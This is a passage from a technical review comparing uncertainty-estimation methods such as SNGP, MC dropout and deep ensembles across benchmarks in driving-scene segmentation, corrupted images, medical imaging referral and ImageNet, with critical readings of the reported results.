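SNGP had the highest AUROC with every architecture. It was also the most accurate and best calibrated of the four methods in five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture. The exception was DenseNet-201 on GTZAN, where MC dropout had an accuracy of 84.9% and an ECE of 0.054, compared with 83.9% and 0.075 for SNGP. Ye and colleagues nevertheless write that SNGP was consistently the most accurate.

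The test sets are too small to settle the closer comparisons. Each has about 200 clips, according to the stated splits, so one percentage point of accuracy is about two clips. With so few clips divided among ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier could be expected to have an ECE of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, about the range of SNGP's results on ESC-50. Some accuracies, such as 83.1%, are impossible for one network tested once on 200 clips, so the researchers may have averaged several runs, but they report neither the number of runs nor the spread.

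SNGP's lead over the deep ensemble may also not hold against a better ensemble. The one tested here was less accurate than a single deterministic network in three of the six combinations, and with ResNet-50 on GTZAN it lowered ECE only from 0.195 to 0.184. Deep ensembles usually do much better on images. Either the members of this one were unusually alike or the test sets were too small to show the gain.

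Ye and colleagues also tested focal loss, a training loss that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. With ResNet-50 on ESC-50, it reduced ECE on known sounds from 0.106 to 0.049, almost exactly as much as SNGP did. However, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 76.5%, and AUROC for detecting unknown sounds fell from 0.828 to 0.756.

Architecture mattered more than method. A deterministic DenseNet-201 detected music better than SNGP did with either ResNet-50 or Inception-V3, and was more accurate on ESC-50 than both.

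## Driving scenes: uncertainty for every pixel

The classifiers tested so far give one label to a whole photograph, request or recording. A driving system must also locate the road and pedestrians within an image, so it uses semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Each pixel then has its own probabilities and uncertainty, and a good uncertainty score is high where the network has labeled a pixel wrongly.

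*Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2019) compared deep ensembles with MC dropout on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken mainly in German cities. Ensembles improved with more networks and MC dropout with more passes, but MC dropout's calibration stopped improving while it was still somewhat overconfident. The test used only ordinary photographs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022, first released in 2021) added changing conditions and single-pass methods, including SNGP. None of its researchers had developed SNGP, though Google employed one of them and paid for part of the work.

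### The two driving tests

Accuracy is a poor measure of segmentation because a few large classes cover most of a street scene. If 950 of 1,000 pixels show road and 50 show a pedestrian, a network that labels everything as road is 95% accurate. The usual measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels given that label in both the prediction and the correct labeling by the number given it in at least one of them, then averages the results across classes. In the example, road scores 950/1,000 = 0.95 and the pedestrian scores 0/50 = 0, so the mIoU is 0.475.

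Postels and colleagues used a 50-layer residual network adapted for segmentation. They extended SNGP by applying the same Gaussian-process layer to the features at every pixel. Their first test, Cityscapes-C, corrupts the Cityscapes photographs in the same 15 ways as the CIFAR tests, at five strengths.

The second test, CARLA-C, comes from a driving simulator. The networks trained on drives through four simulated towns at midday. For the test, the researchers lowered the sun from directly overhead to 5 degrees below the horizon, and separately increased the rain in four steps. All the test drives followed the same route past the same objects, so only the light or the weather differed.

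### AUROC and rAULC for wrong pixels

AUROC here is the probability that a random wrongly labeled pixel has higher uncertainty than a random correctly labeled one. The second measure, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC), sorts the N predictions from most to least certain. If F(k) is the accuracy of the k most certain predictions and F the accuracy of all N, then

AULC = (1/N) × [F(1)/F + … + F(N)/F] − 1

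rAULC = AULC / (AULC of the best possible order)

A random order scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1. Suppose a network labels four pixels and gets one wrong:

| Place of the wrong pixel, counting from the most certain | AUROC | rAULC |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| First | 0.00 | −1.44 |

Each step that a mistake moves up the confidence ranking lowers AUROC by the same amount, but lowers rAULC more the closer the mistake is to the top. A method that makes a few very confident mistakes can therefore have a good AUROC and a mediocre rAULC.

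Postels and colleagues call both measures calibration, because most of the single-pass methods they tested don't produce probabilities that can be checked with ECE. They describe this ability to rank predictions as a weaker form of calibration, but neither property implies the other. A network that is right on 80% of pixels and gives every pixel a confidence of 0.8 has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

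These AUROCs also can't be compared with those for OOD detection, which measure how well uncertainty separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network gets 95 of 100 clear images right and 60 of 100 foggy ones, and its uncertainty is 0 for every clear image and 1 for every foggy one. If fog counts as OOD, its AUROC for OOD detection is 1. Its AUROC for finding mistakes is only 0.75, because the 40 wrong foggy images have the same uncertainty as the 60 right ones.

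### Results on the driving scenes

The mIoUs below are for undisturbed test images, and the other figures cover all levels of corruption or shift. MIR, an earlier method by Postels and colleagues, measures uncertainty by feature density, as Deep Deterministic Uncertainty does. It also trains the network to reconstruct its input from the features.

| Method | mIoU, Cityscapes | AUROC, Cityscapes-C | rAULC, Cityscapes-C | mIoU, CARLA | AUROC, CARLA-C | rAULC, CARLA-C |
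|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, softmax entropy | 0.503 | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.422 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| MC dropout | 0.506 | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.410 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.525 | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.428 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.519 | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.424 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 0.505 | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.408 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.504 | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.412 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

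On Cityscapes-C, MC dropout was best at detecting mistakes, the ensemble and SNGP performed about equally, and all three beat softmax entropy. On CARLA-C, MC dropout was the worst of these four. The ensemble had the highest AUROC there, but softmax entropy had the highest rAULC.

Postels and colleagues write that ensembles were best on CARLA-C and that SNGP was the only single-pass method that consistently outperformed softmax entropy. Their CARLA-C figures don't fully support either statement, since SNGP is slightly behind softmax entropy on both measures. The differences are too small to mean much without a reported spread. SNGP performed about as well as softmax entropy on both datasets, while the two feature-density methods did much worse.

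In one of the paper's illustrations, the sun is below the horizon and every network labels the sky as a building. Postels and colleagues report that the deterministic network was the most confident in this mistake and was uncertain mainly along the edges of objects. However, they rescaled each uncertainty map by its own average and spread before displaying it, so the maps show where in the image each method was most uncertain but can't be used to compare the methods' overall uncertainty.

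The choice of score may have worsened the results for MC dropout and the ensemble. Postels and colleagues scored the deterministic network by entropy and SNGP by its Dempster–Shafer score. For MC dropout and the ensemble they used mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Suppose every ensemble member gives a pixel at the edge of the road probabilities of 0.5 for road and 0.5 for pavement. The entropy is 0.69, compared with nearly 0 for a confidently labeled pixel, but the mutual information is 0 because the members agree. The pixel therefore ranks among the most certain by mutual information, even though its predicted label has an even chance of being wrong.

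All of the networks were also weak, with mIoUs of about 0.5 on Cityscapes. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) lists networks that score between 0.755 and 0.833 on the same dataset. One likely reason for the gap is that Postels and colleagues shrank the photographs from 2,048 × 1,024 pixels to 640 × 400. The methods might rank differently on stronger networks, which make fewer and different mistakes.

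### Corrupted CIFAR images

The ranking of methods was clearer when Postels and colleagues classified whole images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, measured how well each method detected mistakes on corrupted test images, and tested OOD detection separately. The table includes a method by Winkens and colleagues that first trains the network to tell individual images apart and then uses the density of its features. The OOD columns are for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

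| Method | AUROC, mistakes, CIFAR-10-C | rAULC, CIFAR-10-C | AUROC, mistakes, CIFAR-100-C | rAULC, CIFAR-100-C | AUROC, SVHN as OOD | AUROC, CIFAR-100 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 | not reported | not reported |
| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 | 0.885 | 0.820 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
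| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| Winkens and colleagues | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.558 | 0.992 | 0.921 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 | 0.663 | 0.638 |

On all four measures of finding mistakes, SNGP did better than softmax entropy but worse than MC dropout and the ensemble. Part of SNGP's gain over the deterministic network may come from training, because the appendix lists different optimizers for the two.

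SNGP beat the ensemble at near-OOD detection, 0.861 to 0.758, but not when the networks were trained on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, SNGP scored 0.686, the ensemble 0.756 and MC dropout 0.735. The ensemble's 0.758 is far below the 0.914 that Liu and colleagues measured on the same pair of datasets in 2022. They used low confidence as the score instead of mutual information, which may again explain part of the gap, along with the different networks.

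The paper's test-time results are more favorable to SNGP than the 2020 timings. On a V100 graphics processor, the deterministic network took 0.36 milliseconds per image, SNGP took 0.44 and ten dropout passes took 5.17. Training SNGP took 2.47 milliseconds per image, more than twice the deterministic network's 1.14. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which uses spectral normalization without a Gaussian-process layer, took 2.26 milliseconds per image in training, so most of SNGP's extra training time seems to come from the normalization.

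### Why good OOD detection need not find mistakes

The method by Winkens and colleagues was the best OOD detector in the table, yet it found mistakes no better than softmax entropy did. Postels and colleagues explain that feature-density methods ignore the prediction. These methods rely on the network being likely to be wrong wherever its features are unusual, but features also carry information unrelated to whether the label is right. A network may easily recognize a car in a rare color despite its unusual features, or mistake a wet pavement with ordinary features for road. SNGP is the only single-pass method in the comparison that derives its uncertainty from the predicted probabilities, which is consistent with its better results.

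The appendix adds a second explanation, which concerns the weights. If z stands for the features of an input x and w for the weights, the full distribution of features is

p(z | data) = ∫ [ ∫ p(z | x, w) p(x | data) dx ] q(w) dw

where q(w) approximates the posterior distribution of the weights. The inner integral covers the variety of inputs, and the outer one the different networks that the same data could have produced. A single-pass method keeps one set of weights, which removes the outer integral. It can still recognize an unusual input, but it can't tell whether another training run would have labeled that input differently.

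This may explain why MC dropout and ensembles beat SNGP on corrupted CIFAR images. It can't explain why Deep Deterministic Uncertainty was worse at detecting mistakes than the deterministic network's softmax entropy on all four datasets, because both methods use one set of weights, but the first explanation accounts for that gap.

Postels and colleagues also tested whether stronger regularization of the features gives better uncertainty estimates. They trained small networks on MNIST digits with varying strengths of spectral normalization and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. For the distance-aware methods, including SNGP, they found no clear link between the strength of the normalization and the quality of the uncertainty estimates. They suspect this is because distance between pixel values means little for images. The finding agrees with the 2022 CIFAR ablations, in which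 spectral normalization contributed almost nothing.

### Segmentation and detection benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The newer driving-scene benchmarks compare MC dropout with some form of ensemble but leave out SNGP, so nobody has rechecked SNGP's ranking. The ensemble's advantage over MC dropout has held up better than MC dropout's advantage over the deterministic network.

Lafage and colleagues tested UNet, a segmentation network, on the MUAD set of driving scenes. The ensemble had four members, and Monte Carlo dropout used ten passes. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average error rate as the system accepts increasingly uncertain pixels, so lower is better.

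| Method | mIoU (%) | ECE (%) | AURC (%) | AUROC for OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 71.6 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.813 |
| MC dropout | 68.8 | 1.52 | 1.01 | 0.832 |
| Deep ensemble | 74.9 | 1.58 | 0.63 | 0.840 |

MC dropout improved OOD detection but worsened every other measure. The ensemble was best on every measure except ECE. Lafage and colleagues blame its ECE on data augmentation during training, but the ensemble was probably also underconfident, like the SNGP ensemble on ImageNet. A single network labeled 93.6% of pixels correctly with an ECE of 0.51%, so its average confidence was at most 94.1%. The same limit applies to an ensemble of similar networks, but the ensemble labeled 94.3% of pixels correctly.

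Landgraf and colleagues built their network on SAM2, a segmentation model pretrained on a very large collection of images. They used a sub-ensemble of ten output decoders that share one image encoder, rather than a full ensemble. They called a pixel uncertain if its entropy was above the median for its image, and measured the share of all mistakes that fell on uncertain pixels. A random uncertainty score would flag 50% of the mistakes.

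| Method | ECE (%), clear | ECE, rain | ECE, fog | Mistakes caught (%), clear | Caught, rain | Caught, fog | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.95 | 5.09 | 3.09 | 76.2 | 80.9 | 80.1 | 59 |
| MC dropout | 1.30 | 5.33 | 5.67 | 80.2 | 78.3 | 81.4 | 656 |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.65 | 7.07 | 4.82 | 91.7 | 83.2 | 89.5 | 315 |

The sub-ensemble detected the most mistakes in all three conditions, but its calibration was worse than the deterministic network's in rain and fog. It also lowered mIoU on clear images from 76.6% to 74.4%, perhaps because each training batch updated only one of the ten decoders. MC dropout took eleven times as long as the deterministic network for little or no gain. Much of that time may be avoidable. The only dropout layer the paper describes sits just before the final projection, so the software could run the rest of the network once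 and repeat only the last step.

Uncertainty estimates that rank pixels well may still not identify individual mistakes reliably. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (2025) found that common uncertainty methods were of limited use for finding misclassified pixels in satellite and aerial images, but much better at finding whole images that the network had segmented badly. Uncertainty estimates from vision transformers were substantially better at finding errors than those from convolutional networks.

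Object detection adds a difficulty because the network has to place a box around each object as well as name it. In *GroupEnsemble*, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on Cityscapes using PDQ, a score that rewards accurate uncertainty about both the class and the position of the box. The deterministic network scored 9.4, MC dropout 18.9 and a deep ensemble 19.3. An ordinary detector gives no uncertainty estimate for its boxes, so much of the improvement may come from having any estimate at all. In fog, MC dropout scored slightly higher than the ensemble (17.7 to 17.5), though the ensemble remained better calibrated.

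The order reversed in crowded scenes when *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested three-dimensional detection on nuScenes, a driving dataset with many objects close together. MC dropout and deep ensembles were both less accurate than single-pass methods and had worse uncertainty estimates, and extra dropout passes didn't help. Before averaging, the software has to match boxes from different passes to the same object, which it often can't do reliably when objects stand close together. Segmentation avoids this problem because every pass labels the same fixed grid of pixels.

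## Medical images: blood cells and retinas

A clinic can use a network's uncertainty to reject images of the wrong kind or to send doubtful diagnoses to a doctor. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (Meleti and Nirschl, 2026) tests SNGP on rejecting images. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022; first published in 2021) tests MC dropout and deep ensembles on choosing diagnoses for a doctor to check. Neither study compares SNGP with an ensemble.

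### Blood cells and brain tissue

Meleti and Nirschl trained ResNet-18 classifiers from random weights on two public image collections. The Acevedo collection shows white blood cells, and the Wong collection shows stained brain tissue with amyloid plaques, the protein deposits typical of Alzheimer's disease. On each, they compared a deterministic network, MC dropout (ten passes, dropout rate 0.2) and SNGP. They left out deep ensembles, which they consider impractical for real-time clinical use.

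On held-out images from the training collection, the three methods had similar accuracy and calibration. On blood cells, SNGP had an accuracy of 98.1% and the other two 98.4%, and on brain tissue all three reached 98.5%. Every ECE was between 0.003 and 0.006. SNGP took 6 to 12% longer per image than the deterministic network, while MC dropout took six to eight times as long as the deterministic network.

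The OOD test compared 1,000 images from the training collection with 1,000 from a different collection, and lower confidence counted as higher uncertainty. The table gives AUROC.

| Test images | Deterministic, trained on Acevedo | MC dropout, Acevedo | SNGP, Acevedo | Deterministic, trained on Wong | MC dropout, Wong | SNGP, Wong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (Acevedo) | – | – | – | 0.710 | 0.717 | 0.905 |
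| Blood cells (Jung) | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.981 | 0.497 | 0.499 | 0.856 |
| Brain tissue (Wong) | 0.613 | 0.622 | 0.992 | – | – | – |
| Brain tissue (Tang) | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.992 | 0.464 | 0.467 | 0.448 |
| Bowel tissue (Kather, 2016) | 0.488 | 0.526 | 0.971 | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.879 |
| Bowel tissue (Kather, 2018) | 0.394 | 0.405 | 0.998 | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.845 |
| Heart tissue (Nirschl) | 0.386 | 0.495 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.961 |

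The deterministic network trained on blood cells was more confident about the heart tissue image than the blood cell image in 61% of pairs. It was much better at detecting blood cells from another laboratory, even though these resemble its training data far more. This is expected if confidence depends on the decision boundary and not on distance from the training data. MC dropout changed little, and Meleti and Nirschl found that both it and the deterministic network made confident, low-entropy predictions on many OOD images. SNGP's predictions on these images had higher entropy.

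SNGP was less reliable when trained on brain tissue. Its AUROC on Jung's blood cells was 0.856. By the normal-curve estimate used for the DNA data, SNGP would detect about 59% of these cells at a 10% false-alarm rate, while the deterministic network would detect about 10%, no better than chance.

All three methods had an AUROC below 0.5 when trained on Wong's brain tissue and tested on Tang's. Meleti and Nirschl point out that the two collections are similar and share the same classes. This is therefore a test of dataset shift, and high confidence is justified when a network classifies Tang's images correctly. Whether the low AUROC is a fault depends on the accuracy on Tang's images, which the paper doesn't report. It gives accuracy and ECE only for images from the training collection, so its conclusion that SNGP maintains strong calibration across datasets is based on two tests without any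 shift.

SNGP's gains here are far larger than on CIFAR, where it raised AUROC by at most 0.05 in the 2022 main results. Part of the difference may come from the weak baseline, because Meleti and Nirschl did not test a score based on the deterministic network's features. In the CIFAR tests, such a score detected textures better than SNGP did. The networks may also have been unusual, and the reported spreads probably reflect the choice of images, not differences between training runs. Drawing 1,000 images from each collection at random would by itself make an AUROC near 0.5 vary by about 0.013, and the reported spreads for AUROCs near 0.5 are 0.008 to 0.019.

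The experiment didn't include a deep ensemble, and it is hard to predict how one would have performed. The result would depend on whether separately trained networks assigned heart tissue to the same kind of blood cell or to different ones. Gillis and Trappenberg write that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and OOD detection, but this experiment can't confirm that for medical images.

### Referral in retinal screening

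Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually cause blindness. Band and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks to detect from a photograph of the retina whether the disease is at least moderate, the point at which a patient should see an eye specialist. Their work extended the benchmark in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019), which used a much smaller network.

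In referral, the software sends the patients with the most uncertain diagnoses, up to a chosen share, to a doctor and keeps the network's diagnosis for the rest. A referral curve plots the accuracy of the remaining diagnoses against the share referred. The curve rises if the network tends to be more uncertain about the diagnoses it gets wrong.

The researchers trained networks on 35,126 images from EyePACS, an American collection, and tested them on another 42,670. To study a change of country, they tested the same networks on 2,929 images from India, taken with different equipment. To study a change of severity, they trained new networks without any severe cases and tested them on 3,524 severe ones.

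The ensemble had three networks, MC dropout used five passes, and a dropout ensemble combined three dropout networks for 15 passes in all. The uncertainty score was the entropy of the averaged prediction. The table shows percentage accuracy after referring 0%, 50% and 70% of the patients.

| Method | US, 0% | US, 50% | US, 70% | India, 0% | India, 50% | India, 70% | Severe, 0% | Severe, 50% | Severe, 70% |
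|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 88.6 | 95.9 | 96.5 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 | 74.4 | 93.2 | 98.6 |
| MC dropout | 90.9 | 97.4 | 98.1 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 97.2 | 97.9 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 | 74.5 | 89.8 | 97.0 |
| Dropout ensemble | 91.6 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

Referral worked well on the American images with every method. Accuracy without referral is less impressive than it looks, because only 19% of the test images show the disease and a network that classified every eye as healthy would be 81% accurate.

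MC dropout was the most accurate method on severe cases. All of these images show disease, so accuracy is the share of diseased eyes the network recognized. MC dropout missed 14% of them, while the deterministic network and the ensemble each missed about a quarter. Dropout may have helped mainly during training, by reducing overfitting. Testing the same network with dropout switched off would settle this, but Band and colleagues don't report that result.

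The deterministic network gave poor probabilities. Its NLL on the American images was 1.27, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving both classes a probability of 0.5 every time. Temperature scaling could have corrected much of this, but with only two classes it wouldn't have changed the referral curve.

### A referral example with 1,000 patients

Suppose a clinic in India screens 1,000 patients and its doctors can check 500 of them. The deep ensemble misdiagnoses 125 of the 1,000. After it refers 500 patients to the doctors, 38 (7.6%) of the 500 diagnoses it keeps are wrong, so the doctors see the other 87 mistakes.

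MC dropout makes 132 mistakes, of which about 72 are referred to doctors and about 60 are not. Referring 500 patients at random would have sent 66 of the mistakes to doctors. On 1,000 American patients, the same method makes 91 mistakes, and only 13 are not referred.

Referring more patients to doctors doesn't necessarily make the remaining diagnoses safer. If the Indian clinic uses the deterministic network to choose which 700 patients to refer, about 44 of the other 300 diagnoses are wrong, compared with about 41 if it chooses at random.

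In general, if a clinic refers a share τ of its patients, and accuracy is A₀ before referral and A_τ on the diagnoses it keeps, then

share of mistakes referred = 1 − (1 − τ) × (1 − A_τ)/(1 − A₀)

The next table shows the results of this formula at a referral rate of 50%, where random referral would include half of the mistakes. The OOD AUROC measures how well entropy separates the Indian or severe images from the ordinary test images.

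| Method | ECE, India | OOD AUROC, India | Mistakes referred, India | ECE, severe | OOD AUROC, severe | Mistakes referred, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.13 | 0.376 | 55% | 0.23 | 0.440 | 87% |
| MC dropout | 0.09 | 0.376 | 55% | 0.06 | 0.349 | 98% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.08 | 0.417 | 70% | 0.15 | 0.568 | 80% |
| Dropout ensemble | 0.09 | 0.395 | 52% | 0.03 | 0.383 | 98% |

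In India, the ensemble's ECE is only 0.01 lower than MC dropout's, but the ensemble refers 70% of its mistakes to a doctor, while MC dropout refers 55%. ECE doesn't measure how many mistakes a doctor would see for a given amount of work.

On severe cases, ranking the four methods by OOD AUROC reverses their order by share of mistakes referred. MC dropout was usually more certain about severe cases than about ordinary ones, so it scores poorly as an OOD detector. But severe disease often looks like a stronger form of moderate disease, so a network may recognize it easily and be right to assign it low uncertainty. The deterministic network and the ensemble differ too little, given the spread across runs, to tell which refers mistakes better.

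Every OOD AUROC value for India is below 0.5, so the networks tended to be more certain about Indian images than American ones. A clinic that chose its uncertainty threshold on American patients would probably refer a smaller share of Indian patients than it had planned. The referral curve does not show this problem because it fixes the share of patients referred and lets the threshold vary.

### When the standard test looks reassuring

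The usual measure for a screening network is the AUROC for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones. The deterministic network's AUROC rose from 0.874 on American images to 0.922 on Indian ones. Band and colleagues also checked whether the methods met the British health service's minimum for automated screening, which is to recognize 85% of diseased eyes and 80% of healthy ones. Only the two dropout methods met it on American images, while nearly every method met it on Indian ones. An Indian clinic that looked only at these results could conclude that the networks were ready for use.

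After the deterministic network refers 70% of the Indian patients, its AUROC on the rest falls to 0.554 even though its accuracy is still 85.4%. The two numbers together show that the remaining mistakes fall mainly in one class. Any diseased eye that the network calls diseased scores higher than any healthy eye that it calls healthy, so

AUROC ≥ share of diseased eyes recognized × share of healthy eyes recognized

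If the network were right on 85.4% of each class, its AUROC would be at least 0.73. The actual AUROC is far lower, so the network must do badly on one of the two classes. If that class is the diseased one, many of the patients nobody checks have a sight-threatening disease. A clinic should therefore plot both overall accuracy and the share of diseased eyes that the network recognizes.

Band and colleagues resampled the Indian images to match the American mix of disease grades, to test whether the difference in mix explained the failure. Referral worked slightly better, but at high referral rates it was still much worse than on American images, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed. They suspect that differences in cameras or patients caused the failure.

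Mean-field variational inference was 84.1% accurate on Indian images before referral, lower than all four methods, but reached 92.1% after half of the patients were referred. A classifier that is less accurate before referral can therefore be the better choice for a clinic that plans to refer patients.

### How tuning changes the ranking

For these results, the researchers chose the networks' settings using only American images, or only images without severe cases. They then repeated the comparison after choosing the settings with some images from the new country or of severe disease. The networks still didn't train on these images.

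The table gives the average accuracy over all referral rates, in percent.

| Method | India, original tuning | India, new tuning | Severe, original tuning | Severe, new tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 87.3 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 94.9 |
| MC dropout | 88.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.0 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| Dropout ensemble | 89.0 | 91.1 | 97.3 | 98.1 |

The ensemble's lead over MC dropout in India disappeared, and MC dropout's lead on severe cases shrank from 7.8 percentage points to 1.9. Much of the original difference between the methods therefore came from settings that suited one kind of shift better than another. The Indian validation set had 733 images. A clinic that can label a few hundred local images may gain as much from using them to choose settings as from switching methods.

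SNGP is missing from all of these tables. The benchmark's code is part of a public library that Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) describe in *Uncertainty Baselines*. They list SNGP among the library's methods for CIFAR, CLINC, ImageNet and toxic comments, but not for retinas, and they report no retinal results of their own.

### Medical comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Referral curves are still uncommon in some medical fields. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that 18% reported risk-coverage curves, which show the error rate on the cases a system keeps rather than refers. Only 24% reported any calibration measure, and their median ECE was 0.08 on internal test data and 0.17 under dataset shift.

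*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a newer retinal benchmark, found no method that was best throughout. It assembled more than 242,000 images for diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, which damages the center of the retina. With a general-purpose vision transformer, the ECEs of MC dropout and the ensemble were each within 0.013 of the deterministic network's for all three diseases. Ranking images by the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions gave worse risk-coverage curves than ranking them by ordinary confidence in all nine combinations of disease and network.

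This is weak evidence against deep ensembles, because the five members shared one frozen network and differed only in their output layers and in how the data were split. Like mutual information in the driving tests, the standard deviation also misses cases where all members give similarly uncertain predictions. Jebeli and colleagues also gave more weight to rare classes during training, which probably raised every member's predicted probability of disease, and averaging can't remove an error that all members share.

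Their results for diabetic retinopathy were much worse than those of Band and colleagues on American images. At an error rate of 5%, no method could keep more than 6% of the diagnoses, while all four methods in the older benchmark could keep half. The newer networks were worse at separating diseased from healthy eyes, with an AUROC of about 0.8, and their test images came from many more sources.

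Whether MC dropout or an ensemble is better calibrated can also depend on the classifier. In *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026), a study of heart murmurs in sound recordings, the ensemble had the lower average ECE with one classifier (0.314 against 0.328), and MC dropout had the lower average with another (0.210 against 0.222). All four values are too high for a doctor to trust either method's probabilities without further calibration.

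One medical comparison that does include both SNGP and ensembles is *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (2025), which concerns clinical decision support software. It reports that the methods had similar accuracy and calibration across the whole population but gave different uncertainty estimates for individual patients. Disagreement among ensemble members did not separate noise in the data from a lack of similar training cases, and it failed to flag regions where the networks had little evidence. SNGP's uncertainty closely followed how sparse the training data were.

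This agrees with SNGP's strong results on heart and bowel tissue. It doesn't show that SNGP would be better at referral. Postels and colleagues found that an ensemble was better at finding mistakes on corrupted CIFAR images. Patients can need a doctor's opinion because their image is unlike the training data or because the model is likely to misdiagnose it. A blurred photograph may be impossible to diagnose even if the training set contains thousands like it, which is why Band and colleagues ranked patients by total uncertainty, including the part that comes from noise.

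## Independent comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Much of the evidence on SNGP comes from the group that developed it. Three newer benchmarks, run by researchers who invented none of the methods, include SNGP, MC dropout and deep ensembles. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compares nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) introduces a software library of uncertainty methods and uses it for another ImageNet benchmark. Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods from that library on images that many people had labeled. The last two studies share two researchers and the library's code, so a mistake in its version of SNGP would affect both.

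### Eighteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues compared eighteen methods on ImageNet, leaving out a nineteenth because it was too unstable and needed too much memory. They started each from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for 50 more epochs. They tuned each method's settings and stopping point on validation data, then ran the best configuration with five random seeds. The deterministic network reached 78.5% accuracy.

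The first task in the table below is to tell clean ImageNet images from corrupted ones. The second is to find the network's mistakes, measured by AUROC. The third is to reject the most uncertain images, measured by accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rejection rates. The fourth compares each image's uncertainty with how much human labelers disagreed about it. The numbers are ranks, and 1 is the best.

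| Method | Detecting corrupted images | Finding mistakes | Rejecting doubtful images | Matching human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 15 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Deterministic, temperature scaling | 12 | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| MC dropout | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Deep ensemble | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| SNGP | 7 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 16 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
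| Shallow ensemble | 2 | 16 | 17 | 15 |

The deep ensemble beat MC dropout on all four tasks, and MC dropout beat SNGP on all four. SNGP beat the deterministic network on three but did worse at rejecting doubtful images. These rankings can make small differences look large. On the rejection task, most methods scored within 0.03 of one another, and on the last task, nearly all had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46.

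The last two rows show how much a method's rank depends on the task. A shallow ensemble, which puts several output layers on one shared network, came second at detecting corrupted images and near the bottom at everything else. The Mahalanobis distance came first on one task and last on the other three. It had an unfair advantage on the task it won, because its training included the same corruptions at the same strength. It lost its lead when the researchers increased the strength by one step.

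The images that Mucsányi and colleagues call OOD are corrupted but belong to the same classes as the training images, so this is a test of dataset shift. The corruption reduced accuracy by 27%. The deterministic network still classified more than half of the corrupted images correctly, whether the 27% is in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy. A detector gets credit for flagging these correctly classified images, although a system meant only to avoid mistakes should accept them.

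Spectral normalization appears to help SNGP detect corrupted images. SNGP ranked seventh at this task with it and sixteenth without it. In the 2022 ablations by SNGP's developers, spectral normalization made little difference to OOD detection on CIFAR. It may matter more for recognizing blur and noise than for recognizing new subjects, but the ranks don't show how large the gap in AUROC was. The version without spectral normalization ranked two places higher at finding mistakes and at rejection.

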